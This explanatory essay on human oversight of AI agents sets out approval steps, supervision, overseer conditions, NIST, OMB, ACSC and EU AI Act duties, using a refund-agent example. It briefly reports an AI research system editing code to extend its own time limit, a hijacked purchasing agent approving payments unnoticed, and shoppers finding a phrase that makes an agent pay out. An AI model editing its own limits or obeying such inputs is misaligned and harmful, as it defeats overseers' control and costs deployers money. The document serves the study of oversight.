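# Human oversight of AI systems in use: what it requires beyond approval steps, and who must provide it

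## What it means to oversee an AI system in use

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person watches the system while it operates, judges whether it is going wrong, and can change what happens next. Someone who follows a dashboard but can't stop anything is only an observer, and a stop button is of little use to someone who can't see when the system is going wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that an organisation has to set up oversight deliberately, by assigning it to particular people, training them and giving them a place in its structure. They say its purpose is to reduce risk, and would judge it by whether harm becomes rarer or milder.

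Human oversight has become more urgent with the spread of agents, AI systems that take actions through other software, often many in sequence. An agent that misreads a complaint can cancel an order or pay out money, whereas a chatbot would only write a poor answer. The agent may also have handled several more cases before anyone looks.

Oversight involves four parties: the provider, the deployer, the overseer and the user. The provider builds an AI system and supplies it to others. The deployer is the provider's customer, an organisation that uses the system in its own work. Both terms come from EU law. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a deployer as a body "using an AI system under its authority", which applies even if that body understands little of how the system works. The overseer is the person with the duty to watch and intervene, and is often an employee of the deployer.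 Gaube and colleagues treat overseer as a role that a user can also hold, so a radiologist who reads scans with an AI tool and corrects its mistakes is both. This overlap is common with AI agents, because the person who wants the task done also receives the software's permission requests. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, and that nearly all of it currently falls on users.

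The last group is the people affected by the system, who usually see neither it nor its overseer. Their options after a bad outcome depend on arrangements beyond stopping the system, such as who may question a decision and what repair remains possible. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) treats these arrangements as governance, separate from oversight: "Oversight can stop an action; governance makes an organization answer for it."

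Suppose an online shop buys an AI agent from a software company to handle refunds. The agent issues 2,000 refunds in each eight-hour day, or 250 an hour, every day of the year. Of these, 0.5% are wrong because the money goes to the wrong person, the amount is off, or nobody returned the goods. A wrong refund costs 40 dollars on average, so the 10 wrong refunds a day cost 400 dollars, or 146,000 dollars a year. It isn't obvious whether this is a lot, because the clerks who did the job before also made mistakes. The software company is the provider, the shop is the deployer, a customer-service employee is the overseer, and the shoppers are the people affected.

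### One refund, from pause to decision

Many agent products offer oversight through an approval step, a software feature that pauses the system until a person allows or rejects a particular action. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Guardrails and human review* describes a typical approval step in a toolkit that the shop's provider could have used to build its agent.

A shopper writes that a 60-dollar kettle arrived broken. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, decides on a refund and prepares a call to the refund tool, the software that moves the money. Before the call runs, the toolkit checks a rule that a developer has written for that tool. According to a companion guide, OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the rule can require approval for every call, or it can be a short function that checks the details of the call. For refunds, that might be the amount. If the rule requires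 approval, the toolkit records a pending item and pauses the run before the tool is used. It then gives the surrounding application a list of everything awaiting a decision and a saved copy of the run's state.

The application now has to ask someone to approve or reject the call. In the guide's worked example, the reviewer sees the agent's name, the tool's name and the details of the call, followed by a yes-or-no prompt. If the reviewer approves, the refund goes through; if not, the application can send the model the reason. Either way, the run resumes where it stopped. The reviewer need not answer right away, because the application can store the paused run in a database until then.

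The reviewer sees only what the application's builder chose to display. A reviewer shown just an order number and "60 dollars" can catch an absurd sum but cannot tell whether the kettle was broken. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) counts showing the reviewer the context and recording the decision as parts of the review, along with the pause and the restart.

The mechanism also doesn't guarantee that a person reviewed anything. A reviewer can mark a tool as approved for the rest of the run. The sample program for approvals in OpenAI's documentation approves each pending item in a loop, with no human involved, and OpenAI states that "a person or policy" may supply the decision. A log full of approvals is therefore evidence only that the system received them, though a manager reading it might assume that a person reviewed each one.

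### Approving each action, or supervising many

A single reviewer who has to approve 250 refunds an hour has 14.4 seconds for each, without a break. The shop could hire more reviewers, but then it would be paying people to do much of the work it bought the agent to do.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four levels of human oversight. At the first, a human reviews and approves every action. At the second, the human and agent work together, and the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database. At the third, the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount. A shop that reviews only refunds of 200 dollars or more is at this level. At the fourth, the human observes and may audit the work afterwards. IMDA considers continuous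 human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on leading AI developers as well as academics, goes further and calls approving each action impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions.

In practice, much oversight is supervision, in which a person lets most actions through, watches them in bulk, and intervenes in some. I would call this a different job from approving, not just a looser version of it. An approver sees each refund before it happens, but only one at a time. A supervisor can notice that refunds for one brand of kettle have tripled since Monday, but only after the money has been paid out. How much that matters depends on whether the shop can get the money back. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says that for irreversible actions, including financial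 transactions, review after the fact is not enough on its own where it would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Refunds fall between reversible and irreversible, since the shop can ask for its money back and will sometimes get it.

Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports Anthropic data on how oversight of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, differs with users' experience. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who have completed 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They look to be overseeing the agent differently, not simply neglecting it. However, the data don't establish that the interruptions came at the right moments, and people who stay for 750 sessions may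 differ from those who gave up early.

Product design has moved the same way. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes settings that let a user always allow an action, require approval for it or block it. It also describes a mode in which the user approves a whole plan at the start and can still step in later. The company says it offers this mode because users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue.

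An agent can also stop on its own to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code does this more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to a summary of the same research published on CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*. This is useful, but it cannot replace a rule that someone else has set. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other national cyber agencies, advises that system designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval, rather than leave that decision to the agent.

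### What an overseer needs

Whichever job the person has, they can do it badly for reasons unrelated to effort. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) took reducing risk as the aim of oversight and derived four conditions that the overseer must meet.

A person overseeing an AI system needs to meet four conditions. The first is causal power, which means they can make a real difference to the system or its effects. Overseers lack it if the stop button does not work or if their workplace ignores their objections by default. The second is epistemic access, which means they know enough about the situation, though not everything, to recognise that a risk is near and which action would avert it. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on an action and follow it through. Exhaustion undermines it, as does a task so dull that any normal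 person's mind would wander. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means they want to reduce the risk and have no stronger conflicting motive.

On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is someone who is morally responsible for averting the harm and also intends to avert it. A reviewer at the shop who has 14 seconds and no access to the order history does not meet the knowledge condition, and therefore is not morally responsible for the wrong refunds they miss, even if the job description assigns them that responsibility.

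Whether a person meets the conditions depends largely on the workplace. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure, which reduces knowledge and in extreme cases power, and role conflict, which would arise at the shop if the reviewer's bonus depended on how fast refunds went out. Accountability may make people more attentive, but a reviewer who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops about interface design. Its requirements fit the four conditions and add ideas from the study of work, such as whether overseers find their contribution meaningful.

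Gaube and colleagues turn similar ideas into questions an organisation can ask itself. Is the relevant information available to the overseer, can they pick it out, and do they interpret it correctly? Do they have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and is there an intervention that would work in the time available? Like the four conditions, these questions are about the set-up, and the shop could answer most of them before switching the agent on. It would need results to learn whether oversight then reduces harm. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes scoring oversight not on the mere presence of an approval widget but on how often overseers detect problems, how well they intervene, how long they take and how fully the system recovers.

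### What the approval step leaves undecided

Go back to the kettle, and assume the approval step worked exactly as its makers intended. Several things remain open.

Somebody has to decide which refunds need approval. The toolkit will enforce a limit of 200 dollars, but a person has to choose that number. Wrong refunds cost 40 dollars on average, so no more than one in five can cost 200 dollars or more, or the average would be higher. If the cost is roughly the amount paid, at least eight of the ten daily errors fall below the limit and go through without review.

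Oversight also includes deciding how many errors are too many. Suppose a change in the returns policy raises the agent's error rate from 0.5% to 2%. The shop now has 40 wrong refunds a day, but each request may look much as it did the week before, and a screen that shows one refund at a time doesn't show the total.

For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to make the system fail closed, which means it treats an action as refused if review times out or becomes unavailable. Applied to refunds, this default protects the money. But if every refund needs approval, a reviewer's one-hour absence leaves 250 shoppers waiting, and the software cannot decide who else has the authority to rule on their requests.

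Finally, some bad refunds will go through, with or without approval. Rejecting later refunds doesn't recover money already paid out or find other refunds that the agent got wrong in the same way. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners therefore recommend that organisations assign responsibility for errors, keep a way to roll the system back to a known good state, and test their incident response procedures.

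Four further elements of oversight answer to these gaps:

- Risk tolerance is the amount and kind of harm an organisation has decided to accept from a system in pursuit of its aims.
- Monitoring is repeated measurement of a system in use, often with thresholds, measured values that trigger a set response such as a review or a shutdown once the system crosses them.
- An escalation role is a named position to which staff pass a problem, with stated authority to decide on it.
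- A runbook is a set of written, rehearsed steps for stopping a system, restoring what it damaged and bringing it back.

A customer can buy some of these as software features, such as a pause, a log and a stop button. The shop may have to decide for itself how many wrong refunds to tolerate. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* proposes that developers build the oversight interfaces and shutdown mechanisms, and that deployers choose the forms of oversight and set the thresholds for intervention. It makes whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. For the shop, that might be the provider, the shop itself, or both.

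Views on oversight tend to fall into three groups. The first is that the deployer has to run oversight as a process, because only the deployer knows how serious an error would be in its business. The risk-management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, is close to this view. The second is that the provider should design oversight into the product, because a deployer can see and stop only what the product allows. Article 14 of the EU AI Act places design duties of this kind on providers of high-risk systems. The third is that people review machines too unreliably for either approach to rely heavily on them, so most of the protection should come from other measures, such as narrow permissions, spending limits, automatic checks and a readiness not to use the system at all.

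## The case for oversight as a process the customer runs

One argument for leaving oversight to the deployer is that the right level of review depends on where the system is used. Suppose the company that built the shop's refund agent also sells it to a tax office, and the agent gets 0.5% of refunds wrong in both places. A wrong refund costs the shop 40 dollars on average, but at the tax office it may leave a family waiting months for rent money. No single error rate suits both customers, and review rules strict enough for the tax office would overwhelm the shop with approval requests. The provider could offer both sets of rules, but each customer would still have to decide which one fits.

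The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US bank supervisor, reasons in much the same way in its framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. It suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much power to act the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, while giving less weight to its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents.

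Organisations also differ in how much failure they can tolerate, and a payments office can tolerate less than a research agency. At a Washington conference of government technology officials in October 2026, Joe Croghan of the National Institutes of Health said that his agency has a fairly high tolerance for risk because it does research. He added that AI now gets it to the point of failure in days instead of months (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

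A provider can help with two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer, by building a working stop button and a screen that shows the order history. But it can't direct the shop's employees. The shop decides how many reviewers are on shift, whether they may refuse a refund that the sales department wants to grant, and what their bonuses reward.

Finally, somebody has to accept the remaining risk. The shop loses the 146,000 dollars a year in wrong refunds and saves the wages of the clerks who used to do the work, so it is best placed to weigh the two. This argument is weaker where the harm falls on outsiders, as when a tax office accepts a 0.5% error rate on behalf of taxpayers, who had no say in the decision.

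U.S. bank regulators already hold the customer accountable for an AI system, even if another company built it. During standard examinations, the Federal Reserve and the OCC now ask banks how they govern AI, what risks their vendors bring and whether they have kill switches, as Tolomia (2026) reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus of every routine*.

### What the NIST framework asks for

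Supporters of this view often cite NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023. It has four functions: govern (policies and roles), map (the context of use), measure and manage. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides these into numbered outcomes and warns that they are not a checklist. A companion Playbook, also voluntary, suggests actions for achieving the outcomes.

Eleven of the outcomes bear directly on oversight. The table paraphrases each one and gives an example of how the shop might meet it.

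| Clause | Outcome | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.5 | The organisation determines and documents its risk tolerances. | Management writes down that it will accept up to 15 wrong refunds a day, or 600 dollars. |
| Map 3.5 | It defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight. | A document states who reviews which refunds, and someone tests whether the reviewers catch errors. |
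| Govern 2.1 | It documents roles and lines of communication and makes them clear to staff. | The clerk on the night shift knows whom to phone when refunds look odd. |
| Govern 2.3 | Its executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about AI risk. | The managing director answers for the decision to switch the agent on. |
| Govern 3.2 | Its policies distinguish the roles of people who work with AI and people who oversee it. | A clerk knows when she is using the agent and when she is on duty to check it. |
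| Measure 2.4 | It monitors how the system functions and behaves in production. | Staff count wrong refunds every day. |
| Measure 2.6 | It evaluates safety regularly, and shows that the remaining risk is within tolerance and that the system can fail safely. | If the agent loses contact with the order database, it holds refunds and does not guess. |
| Manage 2.3 | It follows procedures to respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk. | Shoppers discover a phrase that makes the agent pay out, and staff have steps to follow. |
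| Manage 2.4 | It has ways to override or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use, and people know that this is their job. | The stop button works, and the shift supervisor knows she may press it. |
| Manage 4.1 | It carries out a monitoring plan that includes appeals, incident response, recovery and retirement of the system. | A shopper whom the agent refuses can ask a person to look again. |
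| Manage 4.3 | It tells affected people about incidents and errors, and tracks and repairs them. | The shop writes to shoppers whose money went to someone else. |

Very few of these are software functions. A provider can ship a stop button, which covers the first half of Manage 2.4, but a product release can't ensure that a shift supervisor understands she is allowed to use it. Under Map 3.5, the organisation should assess its oversight process as well as define it, so an untested approval step doesn't satisfy Map 3.5 even if it runs perfectly.

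The outcomes also depend on one another. Under Measure 2.6, the shop compares its remaining risk with the tolerance it set under Map 1.5. If a change in the returns policy pushes it to 40 wrong refunds a day, it is well over its limit of 15. Without that limit, it would have no agreed point at which to act. The shop also needs the monitoring in Measure 2.4 to count the errors and the authority in Manage 2.4 to act on them. This is the framework's strongest support for the deployer's side, because a customer who buys the parts separately still has to connect them.

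NIST does not assign all this work to the customer. In their original wording, ten of the eleven clauses don't name who should act, and the other, Govern 2.3, names executive leadership. NIST addresses the framework to organisations that design, develop, deploy, evaluate or acquire AI, so the software company also has to go through the list for its own part. Some outcomes fit a supplier better than a customer. Manage 1.4 calls for documenting the remaining risks to those who acquire the system further down the chain, and Map 2.2 calls for documenting the system's knowledge limits and how people may oversee its output.

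NIST also observes that those in charge of one stage of an AI system's life often can't fully see or control the others. This weakens the claim that only the deployer knows enough. The shop knows its returns policy, but not what the provider changed in last night's update. NIST asks organisations to monitor third-party risks regularly and to have contingency plans for failures in third-party systems they consider high-risk. Both measures are sensible, but they only help organisations cope without the missing knowledge.

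NIST developed the framework by consensus, through public drafts and workshops. It records what many experts thought a well-run organisation should do, but it doesn't show that organisations that do these things have fewer incidents.

NIST also says it is revising version 1.0 of the framework, but no revised draft seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In April it released a concept note for a companion profile on critical infrastructure, which will point operators to specific risk-management practices. In October it published a draft on technology risk across a whole enterprise. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) explains that the draft covers AI along with cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains. The draft advises organisations to express all these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks. That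 would move AI oversight further from the product and into general management.

### How other guidance divides the work

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and regular checks through which an organisation controls its work with AI. Both providers and users of AI can adopt it, and an outside auditor can certify that they comply. Adopters must assess risks and effects on people, audit themselves and have top management review the results. Its list of controls includes dividing responsibilities among the organisation, its suppliers and its customers. The shop could learn from a supplier's certificate that the supplier runs an orderly process, but not whether the refund agent is accurate or whether anyone at the shop is watching it.

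*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) gives US federal agencies more specific instructions. This memorandum from Russell Vought, head of the Office of Management and Budget, is also known as M-25-21 and sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. A system can qualify whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't escape the rules by adding an approval step. The shop's kettle refunds would hardly qualify, but Vought presumes that AI used to decide who continues to receive a public benefit is high-impact.

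The agency must test such a system before using it and write an impact assessment. A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in developing the system then comments on the assessment. The comments go to the official who will accept the risk, and that official signs. The agency must then monitor the system for unexpected circumstances and for changes to the system or its surroundings. It must also train the operators, offer affected people a timely human review where appropriate, and provide a fail-safe where practicable. If a use doesn't meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely stop it.

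The memorandum reflects the deployer view closely, down to the signature. It lets agencies delegate the decision to trained officials at "the lowest appropriate level", preferably those who answer for the programme's results. NIST, by contrast, looks to executive leadership. Vought's choice makes sense because the official who runs a benefits programme knows better than a department head what an error does to a claimant. But the same official probably wants the new system to succeed. The independent reviewer is only a limited check on that, because Vought requires the official to receive the reviewer's comments but not to act on them.

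The memorandum addresses vendors mainly through contracts. Vought encourages agencies to document a product's known capabilities and limits, to consider contract terms on performance monitoring, and to make sure that vendors have not trained a system on the data used to test it. An agency without access to a system's code, model or data must still test it, either by querying it and observing the answers or by giving the vendor test data and getting results back. With the second method, the customer relies on the vendor for the evidence it needs to oversee the product.

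*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, treats this memorandum and its 2024 predecessor as a model of "intermediate instruments", tools that turn broad principles into structures and procedures. The comparison with NIST supports this view, since Vought asks for a particular person's signature on a particular assessment, while NIST asks an organisation to take responsibility for decisions about risk.

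The guidance on AI agents that the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies published on 1 May 2026 divides the work differently. Each of its four main sections on good practice names its audience. The design section is mainly for developers, the development section is for developers and vendors, and the deployment and operation sections are for vendors and operators (the agencies' word for deployers). None of these sections is for operators alone, so under this guidance vendors share responsibility even for the daily running of an agent.

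The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want developers to build agents with features that a customer could hardly add later, including the ability to interrupt a running task, detailed logs by default, and containment that limits how far unexpected behaviour can spread. Their advice also includes writing down who owns the risk and who is legally accountable when an agent is deployed, and monitoring it continuously in operation. They recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and first consider whether they could simplify or drop the process altogether.

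One of the agencies' invented scenarios shows why a well-built product isn't enough. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, gains the agent's access, and changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alarm. The logs look normal because the actions came from a trusted agent. A stop button would not have helped because nobody knew about the attack.

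### Deployers without the staff

The main objection to the deployer view is that many deployers don't have the people to run such a process. At the conference that Will covered, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said of keeping a human in the loop that "we just don't have the resources anymore." He blamed cutbacks, which have also left the department short of contract support. Vought addressed the memorandum to Rojas's department, among others, so the problem exists even in large organisations with written instructions.

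Rojas would keep much of the oversight process but remove the person who reviews each action. He wants agents to have minimal privileges and a minimal role, and would let them run without a person only where an agency has a very good risk-management framework and has analysed its networks. He also wants continuous monitoring and expects vendors "to really up their game". It is less clear whether his department can staff the remaining process, because analysing networks and managing risk also take skilled people.

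Other officials at the event described milder strain. Natalie Buda Smith of the Library of Congress said that staff often propose more AI experiments than her team can support. The library has created an "AI ops" role for the operational work. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, wanted to keep humans in the loop. He compared deploying AI to giving a gun to a child, saying "you are still responsible for the consequences." A staff shortage doesn't move that responsibility elsewhere, but agencies still need people to carry it out.

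These remarks come from a handful of officials and don't establish how many organisations lack a written tolerance, a monitoring plan or an incident procedure. A wider group of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended a workshop on managing AI incidents in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the resulting report, which covers gaps in preparedness and response. The tasks the report leaves for future work include clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. If specialists still consider those responsibilities unsettled, a shop probably can't be expected to have settled them in its contract with a software supplier.

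An oversight process is also harder for small firms to justify, because its cost doesn't shrink in proportion to the business. Suppose a second shop uses the same agent for 20 refunds a day. At an error rate of 0.5%, it makes about 37 wrong refunds a year, which cost it 1,460 dollars. If an employee who earns 30 dollars an hour spends one hour a week on monitoring, that costs the shop 1,560 dollars a year, more than all the errors. The larger shop could spend ten times as much on monitoring, and that would be only about a tenth of the 146,000 dollars it loses to errors each year. The small shop's owner may therefore reasonably skip the process.

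However, the average doesn't show the risk of a rare, very large loss. The owner should worry most about a night when the agent starts refunding everyone, and last year's losses are a poor guide to how much that could cost.

### Starting small

Defenders of the deployer view reply that a process can begin small and grow with the system's powers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend phased deployment, in which an organisation gives an agent little access and independence at first, evaluates it continuously, and uses the results to decide whether to expand or reduce its powers. The large shop could have the agent draft refunds for a month while clerks make the payments. It could then let the agent pay refunds under 20 dollars, and raise the limit only if errors stay within the tolerance.

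Official guidance allows for this. NIST lets organisations choose among its outcomes based on their resources and capabilities. Vought exempts pilot programmes from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer has certified them, and people can opt in or out where possible. Even then, agencies should apply the practices where they can. The OCC tells examiners that banks need not define a separate risk appetite for AI, because AI mostly adds to risks that banks already manage, such as fraud and operational failure. A shop that already reconciles its till every evening could add refunds to that routine.

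For the small shop, a minimal process might be a cap on daily payouts, a named person to call, and a weekly check of ten refunds. If refunds average 40 dollars, the shop pays out about 800 dollars on a normal day, and a cap of 1,200 dollars would limit the damage from one very bad night. If checking ten refunds takes 15 minutes, the checks cost 390 dollars a year, which is much easier to justify than 1,560.

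But this process provides only limited oversight. At an error rate of 0.5%, a sample of ten refunds a week finds a mistake about once every 20 weeks. If the rate rose to 2%, the owner would see a mistake about every five weeks and might blame bad luck. Phased adoption has the same weakness, since someone has to measure the agent's performance before deciding to extend its powers. A firm without the staff to monitor the agent will be tempted to extend them anyway.

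The cap is the most valuable part of the small shop's process and needs the least attention, but the owner can set one only if the provider has built in that setting. The provider is also better placed to notice a slow rise in errors. If 1,000 shops of this size report their wrong refunds to it, a rise in the error rate from 0.5% to 2% would increase the reports from 100 a day to 400.

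## The case for oversight designed into the product

Those who want oversight designed into the product start from cases like the refund cap, which the small shop needs its provider to build. A customer can write procedures, train its staff and give them authority, but this doesn't help if the staff cannot see what the system is doing, understand it or stop it. The provider has to build those abilities into the software because the customer doesn't write it.

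In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent works out from video when each leg of a walking fly is on the ground. It has to match a file of leg movements, frame by frame, with a file that marks when the fly is walking. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves between the two programming languages without adjusting can shift every label by one frame. The code still runs without an error and the graph looks plausible, so a researcher who could pause the agent would see no reason to.

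Like Sterz and colleagues, Passi and Singh conclude that a person needs knowledge and control to intervene well. They want the builders of agents to let a user click on part of an output and see the steps that produced it. They also want agents to show an expert on a high-stakes task more detail than they would show a novice. At the shop, a clerk could click on "60 dollars" and see the order and the photograph of the broken kettle that the agent relied on.

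Some controls work only if the agent can't change them. When Sakana AI tested a system for automating research in 2024, the company limited how long each experiment could run. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A refund cap written into an agent's instructions might fail too, so someone has to put the cap in software the agent can't alter. *AI Agents Under EU Law* similarly recommends restricting an agent's permissions outside the language model.

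Building oversight into the product also spreads its cost across customers. If the provider spent 200,000 dollars on an alarm for unusual refund patterns and sold the agent to 1,000 small shops, the alarm would cost each shop 200 dollars. An hour of monitoring a week would cost each shop 1,560 dollars a year.

### What Article 14 requires of the provider

The EU AI Act turns much of this view into law, but only for high-risk systems, which include safety components of certain products and systems for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The refund agent probably isn't one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* counts customer-service agents as high-risk if they feed into credit or insurance decisions, and agents that screen and rank job applicants as high-risk from the start. Suppose the large shop also buys a recruitment agent, which ranks 400 applicants for 20 warehouse jobs.

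The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. The provider must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Paragraph 4 lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

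- Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies. The recruiter knows that the agent handles career gaps badly, and notices when nobody over 50 makes the top 100.
- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. She knows that a tidy ranked list invites agreement.
- Interpret the output correctly. She understands that a score of 80 compares an applicant with the others, and is not an 80% chance of doing the job well.
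- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. She can move an applicant up the list or fill a post without the agent.
- Intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state, a condition in which it does no further harm. If she stops the agent halfway, it doesn't go on sending rejection emails.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets the article as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not merely be present. Similarly, under the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, a company can't take a system out of that category by adding a reviewer who is unable to overturn its output.

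Paragraph 3 allows two ways of providing these abilities. The provider can build a measure into the system before selling it, where technically feasible, or identify a measure for the deployer to carry out. The provider would build in the recruitment agent's override button, for example, while the shop would be responsible for having someone read the full application of everyone ranked just below the cut. The provider has to identify both kinds of measure before the sale, including those the shop carries out.

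The Act accepts either kind of measure or both, which is a weakness because a provider could build very little and write in the manual that the customer must check everything. Paragraph 4 limits this, because a recruiter cannot override the system unless the software allows it. It helps less when a provider supplies an override but does not explain when to use it.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that because the article requires oversight to be effective, providers of agents may also have to design for oversight that anticipates an agent's actions. This assumes that reacting to an agent's errors isn't effective enough on its own, which seems plausible for a rejection email, since the shop can't unsend it.

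### What the deployer owes, and what the provider still owes after the sale

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. Its *Article 13* and *Article 72* pages, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page, set out the provider's further duties.

| Task | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing for oversight | Designs the system for it and identifies measures for the deployer (Article 14) | Assigns people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) |
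| Instructions for use | Writes them, covering accuracy, known risks, oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read logs (Article 13) | Uses the system as they describe (Article 26) |
| Monitoring | Collects and analyses performance data throughout the system's lifetime, under a written plan (Article 72) | Watches the system in operation and passes relevant information to the provider (Article 26) |
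| Logs | Describes the mechanisms for storing and interpreting them (Article 13) | Keeps those it controls for at least six months (Article 26) |
| Suspected risk | Receives the deployer's warning | Informs the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspends use (Article 26) |
| Serious incident | Reports it to the authority (Article 73) | Informs the provider at once, then the importer or distributor and the authority (Article 26) |

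Article 26 requires deployers to base their monitoring on the provider's instructions. If the instructions don't mention that the agent misreads career gaps, the shop may follow them fully and never look for the problem.

Article 26 lets the shop organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's measures, but the shop has to do more than follow a manual. It must suspend use if it has reason to think that the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, including when the provider got the instructions wrong.

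Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers study results in bulk and may redesign or retrain the system. The provider's continuing duties fit this distinction. A recruiter with a good screen can correct one ranking, but she can't retrain the model. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, providers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone dies and 2 days if the incident is widespread or severe.

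### New dates and an unfinished standard

Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not yet apply because the European Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk rules in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The date for stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment, education and credit, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

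The law firm Cooley explains that the main reason was that harmonised standards, the European technical standards that turn the Act's general requirements into specifications, arrived late. Companies would have had to show compliance before the benchmarks existed. Cooley also describes an exemption for older products. A provider that lawfully puts a type and model of system on the market before the deadline can keep selling that model without the new obligations, as long as it doesn't materially change the design. A provider that redesigns its agent every few months may soon lose that exemption.

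The timetable has some odd gaps. The Commission's guidance and template for the monitoring plans that Article 72 requires are not due until 2 September 2027, only three months before the first deadline. Artificialintelligenceact.eu lists Article 73 as applying from 2 August 2026, so the duty to report incidents would begin more than a year before the duty to design for oversight.

The missing standard for Article 14 is prEN 18229-3, a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as covering terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight of AI systems in any sector. It is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Under the Act these are chiefly providers, whom Article 14 also addresses first. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal,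 a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement.

The German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), came out on 7 August 2026, with public comment open until 7 October. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The European trade union confederation ETUC (2025) reported that the standards bodies decided in October 2025 to let key AI standards skip the formal vote if the vote at the comment stage is positive, so the final version could arrive quickly.

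The table of contents that DIN published gives some idea of the requirements. The draft has clauses on the time available to react, on overload, and on cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time. It groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Other clauses cover the conditions for measures that the deployer carries out and limits to the remaining risk. These headings suggest that a provider won't be allowed to leave oversight entirely to the instruction manual.

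In the meantime, providers can turn to national guidance. AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph in a non-binding guideline. It tells the provider to supply a monitoring interface and governance guides, and the deployer to adapt the guides to its own organisation and run acceptance tests. Under the guideline, the deployer decides how much autonomy to give the system, and the provider builds the mechanisms each level needs.

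For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many. In one of its examples, a smart insulin pump proposes a dose, and a doctor confirms or adjusts it before the patient takes it. AESIA is wary of review after the event, because harm to someone's rights may be hard to reverse. Whatever the level of autonomy, it wants a way to deactivate the system immediately, a plan for continuing the work without it, and a record of the system's proposal and the person's final decision.

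That advice suits the shop, where a recruiter who spends two minutes on each of 400 applicants needs about 13 hours. A company with 40,000 applicants would need more than 1,300 hours, or about 33 weeks of one person's full-time work. The company would be under strong pressure to cut the two minutes to a few seconds, and the doctor's careful look at each dose is a poor guide to how recruiters would review applicants at that speed.

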